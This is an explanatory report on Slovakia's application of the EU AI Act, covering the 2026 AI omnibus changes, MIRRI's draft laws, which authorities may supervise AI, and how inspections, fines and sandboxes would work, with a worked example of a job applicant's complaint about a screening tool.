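# How Slovakia is applying the EU AI Act

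## What the AI Act requires of Slovakia, and by when

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It sets rules for companies and public bodies that develop AI systems, sell them or use them professionally, with stricter rules for systems that could cause more harm. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its parts start to apply on staggered dates between February 2025 and August 2028. Slovakia, like every other member state, has to apply it. The Ministry of Investments, Regional Development and Informatization (MIRRI, from its Slovak initials) leads that work and has drafted the national law meant to accompany the Act.

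### Why a directly applicable law needs a national one

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies without the Slovak parliament having to write it into national law, as it would for a directive. The Act's closing article, which Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)* reproduces in its original form, makes it "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". Companies in Slovakia have therefore had to comply with the Act's bans since February 2025.

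The Act does leave blanks, though, and only the state can fill them. Every member state must have an authority that inspects AI systems, but the choice of office is a national matter. The Act sets ceilings for fines, while the procedure for imposing them is largely national too. In Slovakia the constitution makes these blanks hard to work around, because Article 2 lets state bodies act only on the basis of the constitution and to the extent and in the manner that a law lays down. An official who wants to demand a company's technical files, or fine it, needs a statute that names the official's office and its powers. Without one, companies have duties under the Act and no Slovak office has the means to enforce them. (Data protection and consumer authorities keep whatever powers their own laws give them, which may cover some of the same conduct.)

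### The tiers, and who supervises what

The Act regulates AI mainly by use. Article 5 bans some practices, including social scoring and systems that manipulate people into seriously harmful decisions. High-risk systems are allowed if they meet requirements such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. A system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or border control, or if it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device or a lift, that EU law already regulates and that needs an outside safety check. Under lighter transparency duties, people must be told when they are talking to a chatbot, and synthetic images, sound, video and text must carry a machine-readable mark. A separate chapter sets documentation and copyright duties for general-purpose models, the large models behind assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude, and adds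 further duties for the most capable ones. Most other AI, such as spam filters, is subject to hardly any duties under the Act.

The European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models through its AI Office, and national authorities supervise most of the rest. An amending law known as the AI omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, changed this division in 2026. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises AI systems built on a model made by the same provider or corporate group, and AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities still supervise some systems built on a provider's or group's own model: AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

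This exclusive power covers the makers of such systems but generally not their customers. If a firm in Žilina sorts job applications with an assistant that an American company built on its own model, the AI Office supervises the American company and a Slovak authority supervises the firm.

Slovakia needs a single point of contact even for matters involving the providers that the Commission supervises. A national authority that suspects one of these providers of breaking the Act can ask the AI Office to look into it, but the request has to go through that contact, so a country that has not named one cannot make it. The AI Office then has at most four months to announce whether it will act, or to explain why it will not. It can also ask national authorities to carry out inspections on its behalf.

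### The state's four tasks

The Act gave each member state four main jobs, with these original deadlines:

- **Article 77, 2 November 2024.** Publish a list of the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality or data protection bodies, and that may obtain documentation on AI systems when their work requires it.
- **Article 70, 2 August 2025.** Name at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations that certify high-risk systems, and at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems on the market or in use. One market surveillance authority also serves as the single point of contact for the public, the Commission and other member states.
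- **Article 99, 2 August 2025.** Lay down rules on penalties and make sure that they work in practice.
- **Article 57, 2 August 2026.** Have at least one regulatory sandbox running, meaning a supervised programme in which companies develop and test AI systems with an authority's guidance.

Slovakia could meet the first requirement by drawing up a list and sending it to the Commission. The second is much harder, because the authorities must be independent and have enough money, staff and technical knowledge to do the job. A state that misses a deadline faces no automatic penalty, but the Commission can open infringement proceedings, which may reach the EU's Court of Justice.

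MIRRI put its first draft law out for comment in August 2025, the month the second and third deadlines expired. It planned for the law to take effect in January 2026, so Slovakia would have been about five months late even on that schedule. The bill that replaced it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, seventeen months after the deadlines.

### What the AI omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the omnibus on 19 November 2025 to simplify the Act before most of it began to apply (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2025). On 16 June 2026, the European Parliament approved an amended text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Its resolution, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), already contained the deal with the member states' governments. The Council adopted the text on 29 June. The new law entered into force on 27 July, six days before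 the rules for high-risk systems on the Annex III list would have started to apply.

Those rules now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. For AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, the date moves from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. In recital 40, the European Union attributes the delay mainly to the late arrival of technical standards, which tell companies how to comply in practice, and to the "delayed establishment of national competent authorities". The second reason applies to Slovakia, among other countries.

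The omnibus did not give those countries more time to name their authorities. It amends only paragraph 8 of Article 70, on the advice that authorities may give to companies, and the amended Article 99 has no new deadline for penalty rules. Governments helped to cause the postponement for companies with high-risk systems, but their own deadline remained 2 August 2025. The postponement makes the gap in Slovakia less serious for now, since the heaviest part of an authority's workload has yet to begin, but the bans and the transparency duties already apply.

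The sandbox is the only task for which the state got extra time. The deadline is now 2 August 2027, and a country may still meet the requirement by running a sandbox jointly with other member states.

The omnibus changed how rights bodies obtain companies' documentation. Under the original Article 77, a listed body could request it directly from a company but had to inform the market surveillance authority. Under the new text, the body asks the market surveillance authority, which must hand over the material without undue delay and get it from the company if necessary. Rights bodies keep any powers they have under other laws, including any power to approach companies directly. But their access under the AI Act now depends on an authority that Slovakia has yet to set up by law.

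Notifying authorities are a partial exception, because Slovakia has a default for some of their work. Many certification bodies already hold an approval under EU product law. The omnibus creates a single application for those that also want one under the AI Act, where the product law provides for it. The notifying authority that handles the product law also handles this application, unless the state names another. Certification bodies that already assess such products have until 28 January 2028 to apply.

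The omnibus also added a ban to Article 5, which since 2 December 2026 has covered AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban is aimed mainly at "nudification" apps. A provider breaks it if the system's purpose is to make such material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of how the system works and the provider has no reasonable safeguards against it. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose, so a design studio that makes posters with a badly protected image generator does not break the ban. The same conduct may also be a crime under national law, in which case the state must not punish anyone twice for the same act.

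On the same day, 2 December 2026, a grace period for marking synthetic content ended. Providers of systems that generate such content have had to mark it in a machine-readable way since 2 August 2026, but the omnibus gave them four extra months for systems already on the market by then.

Some changes make compliance easier for companies. The Act used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. It now requires them to take measures to support that knowledge, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Machinery has moved to the group of products whose AI requirements will be set through the law for their sector. Slovakia and other member states may now choose to let companies test high-risk AI in products from that group, such as vehicles, under real conditions outside a sandbox, if they first adopt a framework for such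 tests and notify the Commission.

### What binds Slovak companies now

The dates below come from the amended *Article 113* and the transitional rules in Article 111, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces in part. They are the same in every member state, whatever stage its national law has reached.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
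| **Already binding** | | |
| Respect the original bans in Article 5 | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 |
| Support staff knowledge of AI | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 (milder wording since 27 July 2026) |
| Meet the rules for general-purpose models | Providers of models new to the market since 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI; disclose deepfakes | Providers and deployers, depending on the duty | 2 August 2026 |
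| Mark synthetic content | Providers of systems new to the market since 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark synthetic content | Providers of older systems | 2 December 2026 |
| Respect the ban on fake intimate images and child sexual abuse material | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2026 |
| **Still to come** | | |
| Meet the rules for general-purpose models | Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
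| Meet the high-risk rules for uses on the Annex III list | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| Meet the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |
| Bring older high-risk systems for public authorities into line | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2030 |

The 2030 deadline in the last row affects ministries and town halls as well as their suppliers. A high-risk system that was on the market before its start date generally stays outside the Act until someone changes its design significantly, so a private employer could keep using an old recruitment tool for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2030 even if their design has not changed.

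### MIRRI's role

MIRRI is responsible for EU funds, regional development and the digitalisation of the state. Slovakia created it in July 2020 by turning the Office of the Deputy Prime Minister for Investments and Informatization into a full ministry. The ministry took over the office's digital agenda, including a digital transformation strategy that runs to 2030.

Slovakia's AI policy developed as part of that agenda. According to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, a country note that draws on a 2024 survey, Slovakia had no separate AI strategy at the time. It had chapters on AI in broader digital plans, most of them MIRRI's, and was merging these into one document. In 2020 the ministry had founded a standing commission on the ethics and regulation of AI, an independent advisory body. It also oversaw the launch of the country's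 European Digital Innovation Hubs, which help companies adopt digital technology. In leading on the AI Act, the ministry seems to be continuing this work. No other ministry in the OECD's account has a comparable role in AI policy as a whole.

According to the OECD, MIRRI commissioned a policy proposal that included an analysis of whether Slovakia could set up a Central Authority for Digital Market Oversight, partly to comply better with EU digital laws. The current bill instead keeps coordination in the ministry, according to the headline of *Vláda* (2026), a report on Teraz.sk, the news site of the public agency TASR.

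### How a government bill becomes law

A Slovak government bill begins in the ministry responsible for the subject. The ministry publishes its draft on Slov-Lex, the state's legislation portal, and opens the interministerial review, which normally lasts 15 working days. Other ministries and public bodies comment, and anyone else may comment too. If an institution marks a comment as "fundamental" and the ministry rejects it, the two must meet to discuss it. Members of the public can get a similar meeting if at least 500 people or organisations support their comment.

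The revised draft then goes to the Legislative Council, the government's standing advisory body on legislation, which checks it against the constitution, EU law and drafting rules. The Council's opinion does not bind the government, which then votes on the bill and sends it to parliament if it approves.

Parliament, officially the National Council, has a single chamber of 150 members and deals with a bill in three readings. In the first, members debate the bill's general purpose and decide whether to continue. In the second, committees examine the text and members can change its substance. In the third, members can correct only language and drafting before the final vote. An ordinary law needs a majority of the members present. The president then signs it or, within 15 days, returns it with objections. Parliament can override the objections with at least 76 votes. The law must then be published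 in the official Collection of Laws before it can take effect.

The current bill, which also deals with two EU laws on data, was on its way to the Legislative Council on 13 August 2026, according to Teraz.sk's *MIRRI* (2026). Teraz.sk reported that it had reached the government by 26 August. That left a little over four months for three readings, the president's decision and publication if the law was to take effect on 1 January 2027.

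## Which authorities will supervise AI in Slovakia

Slovakia has not yet assigned any office to supervise AI under the AI Act. MIRRI, the ministry drafting the law, first proposed to do the job itself. Its next draft gave the job to an Office for Digital Integrity, and the version that reached the government in August 2026 names MIRRI as coordinator.

### What existing inspectorates can do

Some Slovak authorities already deal with AI under older laws. *AI laws and regulation in Slovakia*, a country guide by the law firm CMS, lists the Slovak Trade Inspection, the National Security Authority and the Office for Personal Data Protection, and notes that the country has no separate AI regulator. Product-safety law covers AI built into regulated products. Cybersecurity law requires operators of critical services to manage risks and report incidents, whether or not AI is involved.

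These powers only partly overlap with the AI Act. The Trade Inspection could take a talking toy off the market for breaking toy-safety rules, but could not demand the risk-management file that the AI Act will require from the maker. If an employer uses software to sort job applications, the data protection office can look into how the employer handles applicants' personal data, but not whether the maker tested the software as the AI Act will require.

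Slovakia has named its data protection office and ombudsman to the European Commission as fundamental rights bodies, and the law firm Bird & Bird expects more bodies to be added. This status concerns access to documentation and does not make either of them a market surveillance authority.

### The draft of August 2025

MIRRI opened the interministerial review of its draft Act on the Organisation of Public Administration in the Field of Artificial Intelligence on 1 August 2025, one day before the EU deadline for naming authorities. According to Bird & Bird, the draft was meant to settle the powers of Slovak offices under Articles 28, 29 and 70 of the AI Act. Articles 28 and 29 cover notifying authorities and how certification bodies apply to them. Lex Mundi's *AI Legislative Guide* says the draft also contained penalties and some provisions on the duties of operators of high-risk systems.

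MIRRI was to have the main responsibility, while the National Security Authority, which oversees cybersecurity and classified information, and the data protection office were to act in their own fields. The ministry would also have been the market surveillance authority, according to the ombudsman's comments on the draft (Verejný ochranca práv, *Pripomienky verejného ochrancu práv k návrhu zákona o organizácii štátnej správy*, 2026). The ombudsman read the budget analysis as covering new posts and MIRRI's spending on training, coordination and technical support, but nothing for other public bodies with tasks under the Act.

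Administrative lawyers discussed the draft at a Czech-Slovak symposium in October 2025. The resulting chapter, by Matej Horvat and Zuzana Hamuľáková, appeared in *Umelá inteligencia v správnom práve* (Jakab and Janičková, 2026). By the time the book came out in June 2026, MIRRI had replaced the draft with a broader bill.

### The government plenipotentiary for AI

In July 2025, the government created the post of plenipotentiary for artificial intelligence. From September to November, Radoslav Štefánek, who then held the post, audited how ready the state was for AI. He held more than 20 meetings with the leaders of ministries and other central bodies, including the interior, economy and health ministries and the competition and nuclear regulators. At three round tables, experts looked more closely at online child protection, data centres, and language models for public administration.

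The results went into *Vízia AI pre Slovensko* (2025), a "vision" for AI that the ministry MIRRI SR wrote with the plenipotentiary. There were some good projects but very little coordination. Ministries were buying AI tools separately and missing out on millions of euros in savings. State registers held data too messy for machine learning. Officials wavered between fear of breaking data protection law and uncontrolled use of unsecured public AI tools.

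The vision proposes centralising how the state itself uses AI. MIRRI is to provide common methods and oversee common technical, security and ethical standards, working closely with the plenipotentiary. The document's criticism that Slovakia lacks a central authority concerns purchasing, so it is not an argument for a single market supervisor. The governance chapter gives the plenipotentiary no power to inspect a company's AI system or fine the company. He can bring ministries together, but he would need a statute to give him those enforcement powers.

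### The 2026 bill and the Office for Digital Integrity

The bill that followed, file LP/2026/17, covers artificial intelligence and European data regulation. Its early 2026 version made an Office for Digital Integrity (*Úrad digitálnej integrity*) the market surveillance authority, according to the ombudsman's comments on that version (*Pripomienky verejného ochrancu práv k návrhu zákona o umelej inteligencii*).

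It remains unclear whether this was to be a new body or an existing one under a new name. The evidence suggests it was not the data protection office (Úrad na ochranu osobných údajov) renamed, although that office would be an obvious candidate because it already supervises a large part of digital life. The office drafted a reform of data protection law in 2025. Its annual report, *Správa o stave ochrany osobných údajov za rok 2025*, describes a new act that would regulate the office's position under its present name. The ombudsman also refers to the data protection office separately.

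A new body therefore seems somewhat more likely, although MIRRI could also have meant to convert another regulator. Judging only by the names, the Office for Digital Integrity seems to derive from the Central Authority for Digital Market Oversight in MIRRI's earlier policy proposal.

### Why the bill also covers data

The Data Act gives users of connected products, from cars to factory machines, access to the data they generate. It also makes changing cloud providers easier. The Data Governance Act regulates companies that act as go-betweens in data sharing, organisations that collect data donated for the public good, and the re-use of protected data that public bodies hold.

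The bill is meant to meet Slovakia's obligations under these two laws and the AI Act, according to Teraz.sk. Like the AI Act, the data laws apply directly and require each state to name competent authorities and set penalties, so one bill can cover all three. The ministry's vision of December 2025 had already called for a modern data law because the current rules often hinder data exchange between state institutions.

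The data part may soon change. According to the data protection office's report, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to repeal the Data Governance Act and move its relevant parts into the Data Act. If the EU adopts that plan, Slovakia will have to adjust any provisions that refer to the repealed law.

### The version before the government

The Teraz.sk headline of 26 August 2026 describes the ministry as coordinating AI supervision, which could mean either of two arrangements. MIRRI could again be the main market surveillance authority, as in the 2025 draft, or it could coordinate several authorities, including the Office for Digital Integrity if that office survives. The office's future is therefore still unclear.

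The AI Act requires each member state's single point of contact to be a market surveillance authority. If MIRRI is to be Slovakia's contact for the Commission and other member states, it therefore needs surveillance powers of its own in at least some areas, not just a coordinating role.

The bill's last confirmed stage is its arrival at the government. It is unconfirmed whether ministers approved it, or whether parliament has since given it a print number, a reading or a vote. The bill is separate from the data protection reform, with which it is easily confused. MLex's *Slovakia approves new personal data protection laws* (2026) reports that the government approved the data protection bills on the same day, 26 August, and sent them to parliament. With less than four weeks left until 1 January 2027, the AI bill can take effect on time only if parliament has already done most of its work or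 uses the fast-track procedure, which Slovak law reserves for exceptional circumstances.

### What the AI Act decides for each sector

The August headline does not show how the bill divides the sectors, but Article 74 of the AI Act limits Slovakia's choice by setting a default authority for several of them. The table matches these defaults with the Slovak bodies that fit them today. Apart from two plans by MIRRI, the last column lists existing responsibilities under other laws. None of its entries is a designation under the AI Act.

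| Sector or task | Role | Rule in the AI Act | Slovak body that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | Market surveillance | The authority that already inspects the product | Slovak Trade Inspection for toys; State Institute for Drug Control for medical devices |
| High-risk AI in financial services, such as a bank's credit scoring | Market surveillance | The financial supervisor | National Bank of Slovakia |
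| High-risk AI for policing, border control, justice and elections | Market surveillance | The data protection authority, or another that is equally independent | Office for Personal Data Protection |
| Most other high-risk uses, such as hiring and education | Market surveillance | The state chooses | MIRRI in the 2025 draft; Office for Digital Integrity in early 2026 |
| Approval of certification bodies | Notifying | The state chooses, with a default for bodies already approved under product law | Slovak Office of Standards, Metrology and Testing, for product law |
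| Contact for the public, the Commission and other states | Single point of contact | One of the market surveillance authorities | MIRRI, if it has surveillance powers |

For products and finance, the state may pick a different authority if it ensures that this authority coordinates with the usual one. The choice is narrower for police, border, justice and election systems, where the authority must meet the conditions that EU law sets for data protection supervisors in policing, including complete independence from outside instructions. A ministry cannot meet these conditions because a member of the government runs it.

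MIRRI therefore cannot supervise all AI in Slovakia, regardless of the bill's provisions on coordination. An Office for Digital Integrity could in principle have done so if the law had made it independent enough and had used the exceptions for products and finance.

### One authority or several

The main argument for giving most of the work to one authority is that few inspectors can examine a machine-learning model, and a country of about 5.4 million would struggle to hire a team of them for every regulator. With one main authority, a company in Prešov that sells hiring software also knows whom to ask and is less likely to get two different interpretations of the same rule.

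Sectoral regulators already know the fields where AI systems are used. The National Bank of Slovakia examines how banks judge their borrowers, so it would need to learn about the AI but not about lending. If a new central office took over credit scoring, two authorities would inspect the same model.

Giving new tasks to existing regulators also takes money and staff. The data protection office received 9,827 submissions in 2025, 49% more than the year before, and opened 876 administrative proceedings, up 86%. It will need more staff if it also has to supervise AI used by the police and border authorities. By the ombudsman's reading, the budget of the 2025 draft had no money for that.

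In other EU countries, draft arrangements tended to centralise the notifying authority and split market surveillance among several bodies, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025), a comparison of national plans. It also found that most member states were running late a week before the August 2025 deadline. EU law leaves them a wide choice of institution. The library of the Hungarian parliament mentions competition and data protection authorities, cybersecurity agencies and entirely new bodies as possibilities (Országgyűlési Könyvtár, 2025).

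Member states' choices of AI supervisory authorities vary widely within what the law allows. In April 2026 the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed single points of contact for only eight of the 27 member states, and three of those designations awaited final adoption.

| Country | Single point of contact | Kind of body |
|---|---|---|
| Cyprus | Commissioner of Communications | Communications regulator |
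| Ireland | Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment | Minister |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency | Cybersecurity agency |
| Latvia | Consumer Rights Protection Centre | Consumer protection body |
| Lithuania | Communications Regulatory Authority | Communications regulator |
| Luxembourg (pending) | National Commission for Data Protection | Data protection authority |
| Slovenia (pending) | Agency for Communication Networks and Services | Communications regulator |
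| Spain (pending) | Spanish Artificial Intelligence Surveillance Agency | Specialised AI agency |

The entry for Slovakia was blank, as were those for its EU neighbours, Austria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland. Slovakia was late, as were many other countries, but a blank entry does not mean that a country has made no choice. The Czech entry was still blank although, according to a one-page overview by I-STAR, the government had picked its telecommunications office as the main market surveillance authority.

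The mixed model seems to suit a small state better. One authority would supervise the uses of AI that have no natural supervisor, such as hiring, and lend its specialists to the sectoral regulators. The 2025 draft partly followed this model by leaving the National Security Authority and the data protection office in charge of their own fields. Whether a ministry should be the central authority is still disputed.

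### Whether a ministry can be independent enough

Article 70 requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". This requirement is weaker than the one for data protection authorities, which must be completely independent and may not take instructions from anyone. EU product-safety law uses almost the same words as Article 70, and the Slovak Trade Inspection works under that law even though it is subordinate to the Ministry of Economy. An authority therefore probably does not breach Article 70 just by being part of a ministry.

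Ireland's entry on the Commission's list only partly supports this reading. The Irish minister is the point of contact, while various existing regulators enforce the Act in their own sectors. MIRRI would have had a bigger role under the 2025 draft, as both the main authority and the market surveillance authority.

Slovakia's data protection office has stronger guarantees of independence than a ministry. Parliament elects and removes the office's head on the government's proposal. The head serves a five-year term, with at most two terms in a row. Once the office's budget for the year is approved, only parliament can cut it. A minister has no fixed term and answers to the same government whose AI systems the ministry might have to inspect.

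The greater difficulty is that MIRRI's other work could conflict with its role as market surveillance authority. In the vision, the ministry and the plenipotentiary propose buying AI licences centrally for the whole state and adapting open models to state data. They also want to attract investors in AI data centres with a package of energy, land and connectivity. If MIRRI selected and recommended a system for ministries to use in assessing benefit claims, and the system turned out to treat some applicants unfairly, MIRRI would have to investigate its own choice. The ombudsman has asked what happens when the ministry is itself suspected of breaking the rules, and found no answer in the 2025 draft.

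A separate unit inside MIRRI, whose head the minister could not instruct in individual cases, would reduce the conflict. So would a rule that sends any case involving the ministry's own systems to another authority. The Czech plan separates the roles more by having the Ministry of Industry and Trade draft the law and coordinate the work, while the telecommunications office carries out inspections.

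## Inspections, fines and the regulatory sandbox

When Slovak officials act on a complaint about an AI system, the AI Act will determine what they may demand and order, while Slovak law will govern how they conduct the case. MIRRI's draft of August 2025 set out a procedure from complaint to fine, which Matej Horvat and Zuzana Hamuľáková analyse in the volume by Jakab and Janičková. The procedure and fines in the 2026 bill remain unconfirmed, so the Slovak steps below are those of the 2025 draft and may have changed.

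### A job applicant's complaint

Suppose that in spring 2028 a woman applies for a job at a car-parts maker in Žilina. The employer uses a screening tool that a small company in Prešov built and put on the market that year. The tool gives her a low score, and the employer rejects her. A long illness left a gap in her CV, and she suspects that the tool marks down everyone with such a gap. The Prešov company is the tool's provider and the employer is its deployer. (The high-risk rules for hiring tools start in December 2027, so the same complaint a year earlier would have had much less law behind it.)

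Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority. Under the 2025 draft, MIRRI would have handled these complaints according to Slovakia's general Complaints Act, which normally gives an office 60 working days to deal with a complaint.

The authority must take the applicant's complaint into account in its surveillance work, but the AI Act does not entitle her to a ruling on her own case, and the authority cannot award her compensation or the job. Article 86 may help her more because it lets her ask the employer for a clear explanation of the tool's role in the decision, which she could then use in a discrimination claim before a court.

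### Inspection and corrective orders

If the complaint looks serious, the authority can investigate both companies. Article 74 of the AI Act gives it full access to the provider's documentation and to the training, validation and testing data behind a high-risk system. The authority can demand the source code only if checks based on the data and documents have proved insufficient and it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

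The employer has its own duties under Article 26. It must keep the tool's logs for at least six months, assign a competent person to oversee the tool and tell applicants about its use. An inspector in Žilina would therefore ask for the logs, the name of that person and the notice to applicants.

Under the Slovak draft, MIRRI would have inspected companies under the general law on control in the state administration, on site if necessary. Its inspectors would have established the facts, the causes of any shortcomings and the resulting harm, and later checked whether the company had corrected the shortcomings.

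Someone may have to test the tool on health data to find out whether it disadvantages people who have been ill, but data protection law allows companies to use such data only in limited cases. The AI Act originally made an exception for providers of high-risk systems that need the data to detect and correct bias. The omnibus extends this exception to deployers and to other AI systems, subject to strict safeguards, according to the recitals in Rada Európskej únie's *Návrh nariadenia Európskeho parlamentu a Rady, ktorým sa menia nariadenia (EÚ) 2024/1689* (2026), a Slovak version of the Council of the EU's text. The employer could therefore also run the test if it had the necessary data.

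Under Article 79 of the AI Act, an authority with sufficient reason to believe that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority orders the company to fix it, withdraw it from the market or recall it from users. The company has at most 15 working days to comply, unless the product law for its sector sets a shorter period. If it does nothing, the authority can restrict or ban the system in Slovakia and must inform the Commission and the other member states.

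The 2025 draft would also have let MIRRI issue interim measures to prevent a risk before deciding on a fine. Fine proceedings would have opened automatically when the measure was delivered to the company, and an appeal would not have suspended the measure. MIRRI could therefore have made an employer, for example, stop using an AI tool while the case was pending.

Horvat and Hamuľáková found the timing unclear, because one paragraph allowed interim measures before fine proceedings and another mentioned them during the proceedings. The second paragraph may simply have preserved the power that the Administrative Code already gives offices in pending cases. Their concern about court review seems more serious. Slovak administrative courts review preliminary decisions only if they could have harmed the party's own rights, so a company would first have to show such harm. A company that had to take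 its only product off the market could probably show this easily, but an employer that had to sort applications by hand for a month might struggle.

### How high a fine can be

Article 99 of the AI Act sets three ceilings for fines, each given as a fixed amount and a share of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. The compliance site agentliability-eu stresses that these are maximums, and there is no mandatory minimum.

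In the example, the Prešov company has a turnover of €20 million and qualifies as a small or medium-sized firm. The employer belongs to a group with a turnover of €1 billion.

| Breach | Ceiling in the AI Act | Prešov company (€20 million) | Employer's group (€1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | €35 million or 7% | €1.4 million | €70 million |
| Most other breaches, including deployers' duties | €15 million or 3% | €600,000 | €30 million |
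| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €200,000 | €10 million |

The employer's ceiling is fifty times higher, although both companies may have contributed to the same rejection. The employer's own size in Slovakia hardly affects its ceiling. Under the 2025 draft, turnover meant the total from all countries, and for a company in a group that prepares consolidated accounts, it meant the top parent's consolidated turnover. A Slovak subsidiary with 80 employees would therefore have faced a ceiling based on the whole group's turnover. Horvat and Hamuľáková questioned whether this definition matched the Act's wording, "worldwide annual turnover" for the preceding financial year. The two wordings should give the same result in most cases.

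Since the omnibus, the lower ceiling probably also covers small mid-caps. These are companies too large to count as small or medium-sized firms, but with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. The Commission's proposal extended the lower ceiling to them, but Recital 6 of the version that Parliament adopted is more general and allows for extending the Act's measures for small operators to mid-caps "where appropriate". For a mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the ceiling for most breaches would fall from €15 million to €3 million.

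### Setting and appealing a fine

When setting a fine within the ceiling, the authority must weigh the circumstances listed in Article 99, including how many people the breach affected, whether the company acted intentionally, how well it cooperated and what it did to limit the harm. If the Prešov company had tested its tool for bias, missed the problem and corrected it within days, it should pay far less than €600,000. The equivalent paragraph in the Slovak draft mentioned only the nature, seriousness, duration and consequences of the breach. Horvat and Hamuľáková considered it unnecessary, since the Act's longer list applies anyway.

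They had stronger objections to how the draft defined the offences. The draft identified them only through examples in a footnote, although a person should be able to tell from the law exactly what is punishable. The AI Act fills part of the gap, because Article 99 lists most of the duties that carry the €15 million ceiling. It sets no ceiling for some others, such as the duty to explain a decision to a rejected job applicant. If Slovakia wants to punish an employer that refuses to explain, it must clearly make that refusal an offence in its own law.

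The draft was also confusing about banned practices. Its explanatory memorandum excluded the implementation of Article 5, which contains the bans, yet the draft let MIRRI fine breaches of duties under the AI Act in general. A company facing a fine for social scoring could have argued that MIRRI had no power to impose it. The 2026 bill needs to settle this, because the bans carry the highest fines and already apply.

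MIRRI would have had five years from the breach to impose a fine. The company would have had to pay within 30 days of the decision becoming final, and the state could have started enforcement up to five years after that deadline. Horvat and Hamuľáková calculated that the state might still be collecting a fine ten years after the offence. They called this disproportionate and noted that the Administrative Code allows only three years for enforcement.

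The draft left appeals largely to that code. A company has 15 days to challenge a ministry's decision, and the minister rules on the challenge after a special commission makes a proposal. If the minister upholds the fine, the company can go to an administrative court, which can reduce it. This would worsen the independence problem at MIRRI, because the politician who heads the ministry would rule on its fines before any judge reviewed them.

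Under the draft, a fine was the mildest penalty MIRRI could impose, although the AI Act expressly allows warnings and other non-monetary measures. MIRRI could still have ordered corrections without imposing a penalty. But for a small firm that forgot to tell applicants about its screening tool and corrected this the same day, a formal warning would be more sensible than a fine or no penalty.

Under Article 99, each member state decides whether public bodies can be fined. Horvat and Hamuľáková describe no rule on this in the 2025 draft, and whether the 2026 bill contains one is unconfirmed. The case for fining towns is stronger than for fining ministries. Fines would have gone to the state budget, so a ministry's fine would only have moved money within the state, while a town would have lost money from its own budget. If a ministry used a faulty system to assess benefit claims, an order to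 stop using it would probably matter more than a fine.

### What authorities can enforce before the law takes effect

The bans, the transparency duties and the duty to support staff knowledge of AI already bind Slovak companies. But an office that the state has not designated cannot use the AI Act to demand training data, order a company to withdraw a system, impose the fines above or process complaints under Article 85.

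AI in products is a partial exception. According to CMS, Act No. 318/2025 amended the law on product conformity assessment to refer to and enforce certain duties and penalties under the AI Act. The amendment has applied since 1 January 2026. It may give product inspectors a legal basis that other offices lack, but it should have little practical effect for now because the high-risk rules for AI in products start only in August 2028.

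Other laws give people some protection in the meantime. If the applicant from Žilina had received her rejection in December 2026, she could have complained to the Office for Personal Data Protection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the *SCHUFA* case that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an employer that rejects everyone below a certain score may not escape the rule by having a manager click "confirm". The office can order the employer to stop processing her data and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

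Consumer law would help a customer misled by an online shop's chatbot about a price or a guarantee, but not a job applicant, who is not a consumer. CMS notes that the rules against unfair commercial practices also cover AI in advertising and product rankings. The Slovak Trade Inspection can ban unfair practices.

Protection is uneven under the newest ban, which prohibits apps that make fake intimate images of people without their consent (Teraz.sk, *AI Act zakazuje aplikácie na falošné intímne zábery bez súhlasu*, 2026). The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. A victim in Slovakia can go to the police if the conduct is a crime, complain to the data protection office or sue under the Civil Code, which protects a person's likeness. These routes mostly deal with one image and one victim. Slovakia needs a designated authority to remove the app itself from the market under the AI Act, unless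 the Commission's AI Office supervises the app.

A new authority will probably be unable to fine companies for what they did before it had that power. The duties have applied since 2025 or 2026, but the Slovak constitution does not allow the state to punish someone under a later, harsher law, and courts apply similar principles to administrative fines. If a company breaks a ban in December 2026 and stops before the law takes effect, it may therefore escape a fine under the AI Act. If it carries on, the authority could punish the part of the breach after that date.

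### How a sandbox works

Companies can also join a regulatory sandbox, which lets them deal with the authority before any problem arises. They take part for a limited time, usually before putting their AI system on the market. Articles 57 and 58 of the AI Act contain the main rules for sandboxes.

If the Prešov company had applied to a sandbox before launching its screening tool, the authority would have judged its application against public criteria and replied within three months. As a small firm, the company would normally have paid nothing. It would then have agreed a plan with the authority covering what it would test, how, for how long and under what conditions. For example, it might have run the tool on old job applications to see whether the tool ranked people with career gaps lower than equally qualified people without them.

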